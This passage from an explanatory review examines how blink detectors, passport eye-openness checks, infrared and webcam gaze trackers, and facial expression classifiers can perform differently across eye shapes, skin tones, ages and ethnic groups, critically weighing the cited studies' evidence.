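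These data come from one driver, who wore glasses and was filmed by a dashboard camera, so they can't show how much of the error came from eye shape. The driver's median ratio was about 0.3, much closer to Emil's than to Fay's. The risk depends on the resting ratio in the recording, which a researcher can look up in the data and shouldn't guess from a participant's appearance.

Another option is to look for the movement of a blink instead of using a level. Wolter and colleagues fit one plane to the 3D landmarks of the upper lid and another to those of the lower lid, and measure the angle between them. Their program looks for a fast fall in this angle followed by a fast rise. It sorts the rises and falls into large and small ones separately for each 90-second stretch, so it adapts to the person automatically. A slow change, such as a smile that builds over a second, should also trigger it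 less easily.

They report that the angle varied less with camera position than the eye aspect ratio did. However, the depth of each landmark is still an estimate, since a single camera doesn't record depth. One of their drowsiness measures, the share of frames in which the angle is below 20 degrees, again uses a fixed threshold. If people's open eyes differ in this angle, as they do in the eye aspect ratio, that measure could still overstate eye closure for some of them.

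### Complaints about cameras, passport photos and cars

Several commercial products have mistaken open eyes for closed ones, and a few of these cases received wide press coverage. In 2009 an Asian user of a Nikon camera complained that it kept displaying a warning that someone might have blinked, and reports in 2010 made the case famous. A journalist inferred that the software had learned from too few Asian faces, and people usually repeat this explanation. The case shows that the camera made the mistake with one particular person, but not why. A simple threshold for the height of the eye opening could have produced the same message without any training data.

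In 2016 New Zealand's online passport system rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a man of Asian descent, with a message that his eyes were closed. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality Assessment* (2024), a guide for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software of this kind, links to a news story about the case and calls it "an incorrect rejection". This is better evidence than the camera's question, because the photograph could be checked and the mistake had a consequence. But the message doesn't show what the software measured, since a shadow across the eyes could lead to the same rejection as a narrow eye opening.

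Drivers of XPeng cars said in 2022 that the monitoring system judged them to be asleep because they had small eyes, and a Xiaomi driver made a similar complaint in 2025. Both companies are Chinese and sell most of their cars in China, so a shortage of East Asian faces during development seems a less likely cause than it did for Nikon. Eye openings vary a great deal within any population, so a system can work for most Chinese drivers and still fail for those with the narrowest eyes.

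The cases span about 16 years and three kinds of product, so they are hard to dismiss as the fault of one badly made device. But complaints don't show how often the errors occur. Calculating error rates would require knowing how many people with similar eyes used the same product without trouble, and how often it made the same mistake with everyone else.

### Drowsiness models

Many drowsiness detectors use a neural network to classify the whole face as awake or drowsy, without using landmarks. In *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019) examined whether such networks would work in South Africa, where most drivers have dark skin and many cars are imported.

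Researchers trained networks on three public datasets. One had videos of 18 people pretending to drive, another had 14 people, and the third, Closed Eyes in the Wild, had photographs of 2,423 people with their eyes open or closed. The networks were right 85 to 99 per cent of the time on pictures held back from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on 30,348 images from online videos of South Africans with a wide range of skin tones. The accuracy of the networks trained on the two small datasets fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers.

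The 50 per cent is the accuracy for the whole South African test set, including light-skinned people, and not for dark-skinned people alone. A network that guesses for everybody is useless but not necessarily biased. This one was trained on only 14 or 18 people, so it may have learned the look of those particular faces and recordings, and the new videos differed from the training videos in much more than skin tone.

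The third network's accuracy dropped only slightly, so anyone looking at just its overall score would have thought it was fine. Ngxande and colleagues arranged the test faces in a grid, with similar-looking faces next to each other, and coloured each one by the size of the network's error. The failures clustered in the part of the grid with the darkest faces. Another visualisation showed that, for some of these faces, the network's answer didn't depend much on the face.

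That method is useful because nobody needs to assign people to ethnic groups first, but it only points to a possible problem. The paper gives no accuracy figures by skin tone, and the grid sorts faces by raw pixel brightness, so dark skin and dim lighting can end up in the same corner. The result is a good reason to test a drowsiness model on dark-skinned people before relying on it, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would perform for them.

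### The standard "eyes open" measure

The largest tests of eye-closure detection across demographic groups are of software that checks passport and border photographs, which must show open eyes. Behavioural researchers rarely use this software, but like a blink detector, it estimates the gap between the eyelids and compares it with a cut-off to determine whether the eyes are open.

NIST originally defined eye openness as the smaller of the two gaps between the eyelids, divided by the distance between the eyes. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, tested seven programs against hand measurements of 107 mugshots. The median error was 0.02 or 0.03 for five of the programs, while the widest eyes in the test measured only about 0.2. For someone whose open eyes measure 0.10, such an error is 20 to 30 per cent of the opening.

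NIST changed its definition in December 2023, according to the project's web page, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. It now divides the gap between the eyelids by the distance from the eyes to the chin, in line with the international standard for face image quality. When the head turns sideways, this distance changes much less than the distance between the eyes.

Neither version compares a person's eyes at different moments, which would require more than one photograph. A low value can mean half-closed eyes, naturally narrow eyes or a long lower face. The measure also depends only on the narrower eye, so someone with one drooping eyelid gets a low value however wide the other eye is. The eye aspect ratio, by contrast, is commonly averaged over both eyes.

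Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, ran the standard's free reference software on four collections of photographs and compared every quality measure, including the one for open eyes, by age, gender and skin tone. Only two measures, both concerned with brightness and contrast, differed clearly by skin tone, and none differed clearly by age or gender.

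This is mildly reassuring about skin tone, since the measure of open eyes wasn't one of the two that failed. It provides little evidence about eye shape, which varies within every skin tone, and Kabbani and colleagues did not analyse ethnicity. They also compared whole distributions, which can look similar even when a cut-off rejects far more people from one group, as with face detectors' confidence scores.

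Gentric (2024) tested the same software on about eight million images from passports and live cameras in *OFIQ Evaluation*, a report from the identity-technology firm IDEMIA. At a cut-off for the overall quality score that rejected 1 per cent of men, the software rejected 2.7 per cent of women, although Kabbani and colleagues had found the score distributions of men and women to be very similar.

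Gentric also compared passport holders from six mainly Asian and seven mainly Caucasian countries and found no systematic difference in rejection rates. This comparison used the overall score, which predicts whether face recognition will work, so it can't rule out a difference in the separate open-eyes measure. In smaller tests of each measure by gender and skin tone, the open-eyes measure was not among those reported as biased.

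*Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability of Face Image* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing that measure by origin. NIST had run the reference software on good-quality immigration photographs of people born in six regions of the world. The software's values for eye openness were slightly low for men from East Asia and women from West Africa, while women from East Asia did not stand out. The usual accounts of narrow eyes would not predict the result for West African women.

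These are the software's raw values, and nobody compared them with the true gap between the eyelids, so the software may have correctly measured slightly narrower openings. A single cut-off would still reject more open-eyed people from those two groups, but such small differences would matter much only if the cut-off were fairly strict.

None of these studies measured false or missed blinks by ethnicity or eye shape in a tool that behavioural researchers use. The geometry shows how a fixed threshold can fail for people with narrow eyes, and the complaints show that products do fail for some of them. The passport results can't be used to estimate how often research tools fail for them, because those results come from still photographs of people who were trying to keep their eyes open.

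### Four tools on the same blinks

Linguists who study blinks also have to choose a tool, and that choice can change their findings. In *Comparing Computer Vision Instruments for Eye Blink Analysis*, Susman, Miquel Blasco and Bulla (2026) annotated 1,078 blinks by hand in eight videos of people talking in French Sign Language. They kept the 650 blinks that had a single function. Some, such as those that mark the end of a phrase or accompany a particular sign, were part of the language. Others gave feedback to the other person. The rest, such as blinks from watering eyes or a change in gaze direction, had nothing to do with language.

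The team then ran MediaPipe, OpenFace, InsightFace and 3DDFA on the same videos. InsightFace is mainly a face-recognition toolkit, and 3DDFA fits a three-dimensional model of a face to each frame. From each tool's landmarks, the team computed the eye aspect ratio, smoothed it over time, and measured how far the lids closed and how fast they moved in each blink. Because the blinks had been coded by hand, the comparison covers their size and speed but doesn't show whether a tool would have found them.

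Three of the tools agreed that blinks without a linguistic function were smaller than linguistic ones. The finer comparison came out differently:

| Tool | Size of boundary and sign-related blinks, compared with feedback blinks |
|---|---|
| MediaPipe | Smaller |
| InsightFace | Somewhat smaller, but not reliably so |
| OpenFace | No detectable difference |
| 3DDFA | Larger |

A linguist using MediaPipe could have published the finding that people close their eyes furthest when they give feedback. Using 3DDFA on the same videos and annotations would have given the opposite result. Only MediaPipe's differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the disagreement between the tools is weaker than it appears in the table. But the 3DDFA result is still a reason for caution, because its *p*-value was below 0.001 before the correction.

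Susman and colleagues note that 3DDFA fits its model to every frame separately, so its measurements can wobble from one frame to the next. That is a serious weakness when measuring a movement that lasts a tenth of a second. But nobody measured the true size of the blinks, so the study can't show which tool was right. Agreement between the other three wouldn't prove them right, since they could share an error.

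Tilting the head up or down went with larger measured blinks in MediaPipe but smaller ones in InsightFace and 3DDFA. Some of this disagreement may come from how the tools define head angles, since they report them on very different scales and may not count the same direction as positive. The study didn't compare signers by eye shape or ethnicity, but the link between head position and measured blink size matters for any comparison between people, because they don't all sit at the same angle to the camera.

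MediaPipe has no exact equivalent of the six standard eye landmarks, so the team picked the closest ones from its denser set. The same open eye can therefore have a different ratio in each tool. A threshold of 0.20 that worked with one set of landmarks may be too high or too low with another, even for the same person in the same video.

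## Where people look: infrared eye trackers and webcams

Psychologists track people's gaze to study reading, attention to faces and what infants understand before they can talk. Most use either an infrared eye tracker, which measures reflections from the eye, or software that estimates gaze from an ordinary picture of the face. The two rely on different features of the eye, so they can fail for different people.

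### How the two methods work

An infrared eye tracker shines near-infrared light, which people can't see, on the eyes and films them. The light makes a small bright reflection, called the glint, on the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the camera image and the glint barely moves, but when the head shifts slightly, both move together. The software therefore computes the vector from the glint to the centre of the pupil, which changes mainly when the eye rotates.

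This vector is measured in camera pixels, and calibration converts it to a position on the screen. The participant looks at several dots in known places, often five or nine, and the software fits a function that maps each vector to the position of the matching dot. According to *Eye tracking in developmental cognitive neuroscience* (Hessels and Hooge, 2019), a calibrated tracker can report gaze position up to a thousand times a second, as long as the person sits fairly still.

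Calibration adjusts for many differences between people's eyes, such as the curve of the cornea. But it can't help if an eyelid hides the glint, because the software then has no vector to convert. If the lid covers only the top of the pupil, the software may place the pupil's centre too low, and the error changes as the lid moves.

The other method is appearance-based gaze estimation. A neural network takes a picture of the face or eyes and returns the horizontal and vertical angles of the gaze. It learns from pictures of people looking at known targets, by reducing the angle between its estimate and the true direction. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) explains that this method needs only an ordinary colour camera. Calibration is optional, though it improves accuracy. Without it, the network relies on how gaze relates to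 appearance in the people it was trained on, and may be wrong for someone whose eyes look different.

### Accuracy, precision and data loss

Three measures describe the quality of gaze data. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, define them as follows:

- Accuracy is how close the reported gaze position is to the true one. Researchers measure it as the angle between the reported direction and the direction of a target that the participant is looking at. A smaller angle is better.
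- Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree while the eye is still. One common measure is the square root of the average squared distance between successive samples. Another is the standard deviation of the samples around their average position.
- Data loss is the share of expected samples that the tracker fails to deliver. It equals 1 − valid samples / (recording time × sampling rate).

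Suppose Gita looks at a dot for one second while a tracker samples her gaze 300 times. Only 270 samples are valid, so the tracker has lost 10 per cent of the data. The valid samples average 0.9° to the right of the dot, which is the accuracy error. Successive samples are typically 0.1° apart, which is the imprecision.

Poor precision and missing samples mainly distort fixations, the periods in which the eye holds still. A jump of 0.1° between samples taken 1/300 of a second apart looks like a movement of 30° a second. A program that treats anything this fast as an eye movement will cut one long fixation into several short ones. Another program may raise its speed threshold when the data are noisy, which makes it miss small eye movements and merge separate fixations. Hessels and Hooge report that poor precision can increase or decrease the number of fixations, depending on the algorithm. They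 also cite a case where changing a program's settings reversed the difference between autistic and typically developing children.

Age is the clearest source of differences in these measures. Trackers return less precise data with more gaps for infants than for adults, and Hessels and Hooge say that infants' unsteady gaze doesn't explain the poorer precision. Niehorster and colleagues warn that if fixations seem to get shorter as children grow up, the change may come entirely from trackers recording better data for older children.

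### When an error moves a look to the wrong place

An accuracy error matters when it moves the recorded gaze across the border of an area of interest, a region the researcher has marked on the screen, such as a face or a word. The size of the error on the screen is the viewing distance times the tangent of the error angle, so at 60 cm an error of 1.5° is 60 × tan 1.5°, or 1.6 cm. The table shows when that is enough to cross the border, for someone looking at the middle of each area.

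| What is on the screen | Distance to the nearest border | Smallest error that crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of text 1 cm apart | 0.5 cm | 0.5° |
| Eyes and mouth 3 cm apart, with the border halfway | 1.5 cm | 1.4° |
| Pictures 5 cm wide, side by side | 2.5 cm | 2.4° |
| Left and right halves of a screen 34 cm wide | 8.5 cm | 8.1° |

An error of 1.5° can therefore place a look on the wrong line of text, or on the mouth instead of the eyes, but only if the error points toward that line or the mouth. The same error doesn't affect a study of whether an infant prefers the left or right half of the screen, unless the infant looks close to the middle.

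Small differences in tracking error between people can have large effects near the border between two regions of the face. Suppose the tracker places Gita's gaze 1.3° too low and Hal's 1.6° too low, and both look steadily at the eyes of the face in the table. The software counts all of Gita's looks as looks at the eyes and all of Hal's as looks at the mouth. Longer recordings won't correct this, because each person's error is the same in every sample.

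### An infrared tracker tested on three ethnic groups

Niehorster and colleagues cite Blignaut and Wium (2014) on how the quality of eye-tracking data can vary with ethnicity. The study tested 71 people on one infrared tracker, a Tobii TX300, which takes 300 samples a second. None of them needed glasses to see the screen. Each put their chin on a rest, with their eyes 65 cm from the cameras, and calibrated the tracker once by looking at nine dots.

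Participants then looked at nine dots again, one at a time, for two seconds each. Blignaut and Wium analysed only the half-second that began one second after each dot appeared, when people should have settled on it. They used the raw samples, without smoothing or filling gaps.

| Group | People | Usable samples | Average error | Precision (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 26 | 95.5% | 0.57° | 0.11° |
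| Asian | 22 | 87.2% | 0.91° | 0.15° |
| Caucasian | 23 | 99.1% | 0.61° | 0.11° |

Nine half-second periods at this sampling rate should give 1,350 samples per person. On average, the tracker lost about 173 samples for Asian participants, 61 for African participants and 12 for Caucasian participants. The average error at 65 cm was 1.0 cm for the Asian group and 0.6 to 0.7 cm for the other two. That difference in error could matter in a study of reading but would rarely matter in one that compares large pictures.

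The evidence for these differences is weak. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups differ at all, gave *p* = 0.145 for usable samples, 0.052 for accuracy and 0.183 for precision, all above the usual limit of 0.05. When Blignaut and Wium compared pairs of groups, Asian participants had significantly larger errors than each of the other groups at the 0.05 level, and fewer usable samples than Caucasian participants at the looser 0.1 level. But the pairwise test they used, Fisher's least significant difference, doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. It protects against false positives only when the overall result is significant, which it wasn't here.

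A few participants could also account for much of the gap in usable samples. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that three of the 71 participants had no accuracy value in this condition. If two of them were Asian and lost every sample, the other 20 Asian participants averaged 95.9 per cent usable samples, about the same as the African group. The tracker would then work well for most Asian participants and not at all for two. Researchers would need to handle that very differently from a small loss of samples for everyone.

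Blignaut and Wium attribute the lost samples to narrow eyes, in which the tracker loses the glint. This fits how the method works. But they compared ethnic groups, not people with narrow and wide eye openings, so their results can't separate the effect of the eyelids from other differences between the groups.

They repeated the test with different lighting, backgrounds, gaze angles and head positions, for a total of 21 tests per person. Distance had the largest effect. The manufacturer specified a range of 50 to 80 cm, but at 50 cm the tracker returned far fewer than half of the samples. Accuracy and precision were acceptable only from 55 to 70 cm. Leaning 15 cm towards the screen could therefore increase a participant's data loss by far more than the largest average difference between ethnic groups.

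Room lighting had no significant effect on accuracy, as expected for a device that provides its own light. Some other conditions affected the groups differently. African participants lost more samples when they looked 30° away from the camera. African and Caucasian participants had smaller errors on a black background than on a white one, while Asian participants showed the opposite trend, but it wasn't significant.

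### Should researchers recruit from one ethnic group?

Blignaut and Wium conclude that researchers should preferably recruit from one ethnic group and seat everyone in the same position. In a small study, a more uniform sample might reduce variation in data quality and make a real effect easier to detect. If the groups being compared happen to differ in ethnicity, matching them would also remove one possible explanation for a difference in their gaze.

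As a general rule, though, recruiting from only one ethnic group has serious drawbacks and solves little. The results may not apply to other groups, and a cross-cultural study usually can't restrict its sample this way. Eye openings, lashes and posture still vary within a group. Excluding every Asian participant because the tracker loses data for some would also exclude the many for whom it works well.

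A more direct solution is to check each person's data. Blignaut and Wium point out that some trackers let the operator change the camera angle when an eyelid covers the pupil or the glint. The operator can see the problem in the video of the eye and fix it before recording starts. This may mean seating people slightly differently, which conflicts with the advice to put everyone in the same position. But equal positions don't guarantee equal data quality. Dropping the participants with poor data would bring back the original problem, because some groups would lose more people than others.

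Researchers can also make areas of interest large enough to allow for the tracker's errors. Niehorster and colleagues describe how some of them did this in a study of eye contact within Dutch pairs and within Japanese pairs. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and sat about 1.5 m from their partners. The glasses had errors of 1.73 to 3.37°, while a partner's eyes and mouth were less than 3° apart. The two sites also used different glasses, and the researchers expected facial features such as nose size to affect how well the glasses fitted. For these reasons, they counted a look anywhere on the face as eye contact.

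That choice of area made it less likely that a difference in accuracy would be mistaken for a cultural one, but it also meant the study couldn't show whether one group looked more at the eyes and the other more at the mouth. Questions like that need better equipment, whichever area a study uses.

### Eye colour, eyelids and lashes

*Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* (Nebe, Reutter and colleagues, 2023), a review of measurement quality, describes how eye features and eyewear affect infrared tracking. Data from blue eyes are less precise than data from brown eyes. Narrow eyes reduce both accuracy and precision. Downward-pointing lashes, small pupils and contact lenses reduce accuracy, while glasses reduce precision.

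The effect of eye colour probably depends on how the iris looks in infrared. Brown irises tend to look fairly light, so the dark pupil stands out, while blue irises tend to look darker, which makes the edge of the pupil harder to find. If so, infrared tracking works less well for some people of European descent, for a reason unrelated to eye shape. But Blignaut and Wium found the same average precision for Caucasian and African participants, although all the African participants had brown eyes.

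In visible light, unlike in infrared, a very dark brown iris can be almost as dark as the pupil, so a webcam program that tracks the pupil may locate it less reliably. A program that tracks the edge between the iris and the white of the eye should work better with dark irises than with light ones, because the contrast there is stronger. The effect of dark eyes on webcam tracking should therefore depend on which edge the program uses. These are predictions from how each method works, and researchers would need to test them on the particular tool.

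Pupils tend to get smaller with age, so infrared eye-tracking data could be less accurate for older participants even if they keep still. Researchers comparing the gaze of young and old people need to check accuracy in both groups, ideally at the same screen brightness as in the experiment.

*Eye tracking: empirical foundations for a minimal reporting guideline*, a large 2022 review of eye-tracking data quality, was retracted because a number of its statements relied on two earlier works by Holmqvist that "should not have been used" (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2023, *Retraction Note*). The note doesn't identify the statements or explain what was wrong with the two works. Readers can't tell which of the review's figures are still reliable, so it isn't a sound source for the size of these effects. The link between eye colour and data quality doesn't depend on the review, as Hessels and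 Hooge (2019) had already cited separate evidence for it.

### Five neural networks on Black, White and Asian faces

Akgül and colleagues ran what they describe as the first extensive test of fairness in appearance-based gaze estimation. They trained five published models on Gaze360, a collection of pictures of people whose gaze direction is known. They tested the models on other pictures from Gaze360 and on GazeCapture, a larger collection recorded on phones and tablets. About 60 per cent of the Gaze360 pictures showed White people, 32 per cent Asian people and 7 per cent Black people.

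The table gives the average error of each model in degrees.

| Model | Gaze360: White | Gaze360: Asian | Gaze360: Black | GazeCapture: White | GazeCapture: Asian | GazeCapture: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
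| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

On Gaze360, every model had its largest error for Black people, 0.8 to 1.5° larger than for White people. Errors for men were 0.2 to 0.8° larger than for women. On GazeCapture, four of the five models again had larger errors for Black people than for White people, but the fifth, MCGaze, had an error 3.1° smaller for Black people. Two models had smaller errors for Asian people than for White people, one of them by 2.9°.

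The reversals on GazeCapture are weak evidence of bias in a usable tool, because the errors there are so large. If someone holds a phone 30 cm away, the far end of a 15 cm screen is only about 27° from the camera. A model with an average error of 38 to 42° can't be used to work out where on the phone anybody is looking. The reversals do show that a ranking of groups on one set of pictures may not hold on another.

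Even on Gaze360, the error that all groups share is much larger than the difference between them. At 60 cm, GazeTR's average error is 10.8 cm for White people and 12.4 cm for Black people. Suppose a participant looks at the middle of one half of a 34 cm screen, and the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all directions. The model would put 16 per cent of a White participant's looks and 19 per cent of a Black participant's looks in the wrong half.

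If a White participant and a Black participant both looked left 70 per cent of the time, the measured figures would be about 64 per cent for the White participant and 62 per cent for the Black participant. These figures understate both participants' preference for the left. The false difference between them is small, but researchers studying a subtle group difference could mistake it for a real one.

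### How far to trust the group differences

Akgül and colleagues used the FairFace classifier to label each person's ethnicity and gender from their face, and one human annotator corrected apparent mistakes. They left people whose ethnicity the annotator couldn't determine out of the ethnic comparisons, along with 8 per cent of the pictures in GazeCapture. If the classifier made more mistakes on dark or blurred pictures, picture quality could have influenced both the label and the gaze error.

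A more serious problem is that the significance tests treat every frame as an independent observation. Gaze360 has 197,588 labelled frames but only 715 combinations of person and recording session, or about 276 frames for each. Many frames of one person in the same lighting are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of frames from different people.

We can estimate how much this matters. When observations come in clusters of size *m*, the *t* value, which measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, should be divided by roughly

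√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in error that comes from stable differences between clusters. Suppose that ρ is only 0.1 and that the test set also has 276 frames per cluster. The divisor is then 5.3. The largest *t* value for the comparison between Black and White people on Gaze360 was 7.9, and it would fall to 1.5, which is not statistically significant.

The agreement among the five models doesn't solve this, because they learned from the same pictures and were tested on the same people. A few difficult recordings of Black participants could therefore raise the error in all five. GazeCapture provides more independent support, since it shows different people and most of the models also had larger errors for Black people there. A larger error for Black people is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain and its cause is unknown. Head pose is one possible cause,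 since it helped explain the racial differences in landmark accuracy that Parte and colleagues studied.

### Why rebalancing the training pictures helped so little

If the models did worse for Black people because there were too few of them in training, giving their pictures more weight should help. Akgül and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- Oversampling duplicates pictures from the smaller groups until all groups have the same number.
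- Resampling makes the training program pick pictures from smaller groups more often.
- Loss reweighting leaves the selection alone but increases the penalty for errors on smaller groups. With the mix of people in Gaze360, an error on a Black face would count about nine times as much as the same error on a White face.

The results were inconsistent. Oversampling reduced PureGaze's gap between Black and White people on Gaze360 from 1.5° to 1.1°, but increased CrossGaze's from 0.8° to 1.5°. Resampling reduced PureGaze's gap further, to 0.7°, partly by making it slightly less accurate for White people.

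Loss reweighting increased MCGaze's error from 10.3 to 18.5° for White people and from 11.7 to 16.8° for Black people. The gap reversed because the error rose more for White people. Researchers who choose a gaze estimator by the size of its group gap should therefore also check each group's error.

Five models, two datasets, four group comparisons and four measures of fairness gave 160 results for each method. Resampling and loss reweighting each improved 77 of these results and oversampling improved 68, all fewer than half.

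Akgül and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they did not test. Copies of a dark picture with little contrast around the eyes add no information about gaze. The network may also confuse features of gaze with features of ethnicity. Another possibility is that the groups were recorded in different places and lighting, which rebalancing by ethnicity doesn't change. If poor contrast is the cause, better lighting during a study may help more than another round of training.

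### Webcam tools and infants

Many online studies use a webcam tool such as WebGazer. These tools first find facial landmarks and eye features, then estimate gaze from them (Erel, Shannon and colleagues, 2023, *iCatcher+*). Groups whose landmarks are detected less accurately may therefore have poorer gaze data too. The tools work best for adults who keep fairly still.

iCatcher+ is a program for infants and young children. It looks for the child's face in five successive frames and labels the middle one as a look to the left, to the right or away from the stimuli. Erel and colleagues trained it separately on three sets of videos and compared its labels with hand coding on videos of other children from the same sets.

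| Videos | Children | Two coders agree | Program and coder agree | Frames the program couldn't use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, laboratory or mobile laboratory | 214, of whom 5 Black and 13 Asian | 97.8% | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| Senegal, village spaces | 143, all Black | 98.1% | 90.9% | 17.2% |
| Lookit, family webcams | 83, of whom 1 Black and 3 Asian | 91.0% | 85.2% | 20.7% |

The human coders agreed slightly more often on the Senegalese videos than on the Californian ones, so people did not find the Senegalese children's gaze harder to judge. But the program did worse on the Senegalese videos, falling 7.1 points short of the human coders, compared with 2.7 points on the Californian ones. Skin tone is one possible reason, but the recordings differed in many other ways. The Californian children sat in a dark room in front of a night-vision camera. In Senegal, the light varied more, the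 children sat closer to a smaller screen, and the program had fewer videos to learn from.

Whatever the cause, the difference could distort a comparison between the two sites. When a coder saw a child looking at one of the pictures, the program recorded the child as looking at neither in 1.7 per cent of frames in California and 6.8 per cent in Senegal. When the coder saw the child looking at neither picture, the program recorded a look at one of them in 24 per cent of frames in California and 21 per cent in Senegal. At these error rates, if children at both sites looked at the pictures 80 per cent of the time, the program would report about 83 per cent in California and 79 per cent in Senegal.

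The measure of whether children looked left or right was more robust. The share of each trial spent looking right had an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect) of 0.96 in California and 0.95 in Senegal. A study of which picture children prefer would be much safer than a study of how long they look at both.

Erel and colleagues also plotted agreement by race, skin tone and eye colour, and report that it averaged above 80 per cent across these features. Overall agreement in the Californian videos was 95 per cent, so a group there could have several times as many errors and still average above 80 per cent. The Lookit videos included one Black child and three Asian children, so the averages for those groups describe a few individuals. The test supports using the program on a varied sample, but it can't rule out moderate differences between groups in home recordings.

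The choice of program can matter more than any group difference measured so far. In *Comparing automated gaze classifiers in infant looking studies*, Hagihara, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran three programs on webcam videos of 47 infants, most of them recorded at home. They counted how often each program agreed with hand coding on whether the infant was looking left, right or away. iCatcher+ agreed in 78 per cent of frames, OWLET in 53 per cent and a model based on Amazon's face-analysis service in 49 per cent. OWLET was at a disadvantage because it works best after calibration, which these infants didn't have.

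Lighting and distance also affect these programs. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, *Exploration of factors affecting webcam-based automated gaze coding* (2024), adults imitated the conditions of infant recordings. Accuracy fell when they sat far from the webcam or when the light came from the side, but sitting off-centre made little difference. Parents can correct the distance and lighting if the instructions tell them how.

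In the infant study, Hagihara and colleagues measured lighting by the average brightness of the face in the video. A low value could therefore reflect either dim light or dark skin, as in the test of drowsiness models on South African faces. Measuring the brightness of a grey card in the same picture would help to separate the two.

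## Facial movements and expressions

Programs that analyse facial expressions are either action-unit detectors, which identify movements such as a raised lip corner, or emotion classifiers, which assign the whole expression a category such as "happy" or "angry". The two are trained on different labels, so their errors can have different causes.

### Movements and emotion names

The labels for action units come from the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It describes any expression as a set of numbered movements. Action unit 12 pulls up the lip corners, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 4 lowers the brows.

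Prkachin and Hammal (2021) point out in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* that expert-coded video is scarce because an observer needs about 100 hours to learn the coding system. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) combined the main collections in *Female, white, 27?* and counted only 526 people. In 71 per cent of the frames, the person looked between 20 and 30 years old.

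*Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* (Hsu and Sato, 2023) describes how OpenFace 2 detects facial movements. The software summarises the appearance of the face in each frame, then subtracts the median summary for the whole video, which it treats as the person's neutral face. Statistical models trained on expert-coded video use the result to estimate whether each movement is present and how strong it is.

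Most emotion classifiers are neural networks that learn from photographs with one emotion label each. AffectNet, one of the largest collections, has around 300,000 hand-labelled web photographs. Training adjusts the network to match these labels, so the network also learns anything besides the expression that influenced the annotators.

Some programs combine the two approaches. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial toolkit of the same name from Smart Eye. The toolkit detects 20 facial movements and computes each emotion score as a weighted sum of them. Its anger score rises with lowered brows, lowered lip corners and pressed lips, and falls with a smile. An error in detecting one movement therefore affects every emotion score that depends on it.

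Emotion names also raise the question of whether expressions reveal feelings at all. Ekman held that six basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) contrast this view with Alan Fridlund's theory that people make faces to communicate in social situations. This dispute is separate from bias, because a program could name every expression correctly in every group and still be a poor guide to what people felt.

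### A resting face read as a movement

Faces differ at rest. One person's lip corners turn down slightly, while another has low brows or deep folds beside the mouth. A program given only one photograph can't distinguish a lowered brow from a naturally low one.

OpenFace's neutral baseline deals with this for video, but it relies on the participant's face being neutral most of the time. If a participant smiles in 60 per cent of the frames, the median face is smiling. The program then subtracts the smile, and may score the participant's neutral face as having lowered lip corners.

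Hsu and Sato tested OpenFace on 50 Japanese women who watched other people smile or frown, and recorded the activity of the women's smile muscles with electrodes. In 45 per cent of the three-second trials, OpenFace's score for the lip corner puller was zero throughout. Half of these trials showed smiles and half showed frowns, so the lack of a smile to imitate can't fully explain the zeros.

The study had no other ethnic group for comparison, so it can't show that OpenFace works worse for Japanese women. Imitated smiles are often too slight to see. The electrodes taped to the face may also have interfered with the program, which is why Hsu and Sato had to drop the brow measurements. The result is still a warning about small movements, because a researcher who saw only the zeros would conclude that the women had not responded.

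### Negative emotions on Black faces

The best-known evidence on race comes from *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), in which Rhue ran two commercial emotion classifiers on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to White players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much players smiled. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous, but only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

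*Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue's article about the study in The Conversation, reports that on average Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as White faces, and Microsoft's program rated them three times as contemptuous. These ratios don't show how large the scores were. A contempt score that triples from 0.01 to 0.03 would rarely change a face's emotion label. The scores may also differ because players with matching smiles held their brows differently.

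Misreading of resting faces could explain the result for Microsoft's program, since other features have less effect on the score when a player is clearly smiling. It does not explain the result for Face++, because the difference remained among smiling players.

Khan and Stinson examined two newer classifiers, one trained on AffectNet and the other on a similar collection, RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace, a set of photographs with race labels, and looked at faces that the classifiers labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. They judged for themselves whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face.

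| Observed race | Share of negative labels on smiling faces | Share of negative labels on neutral faces |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
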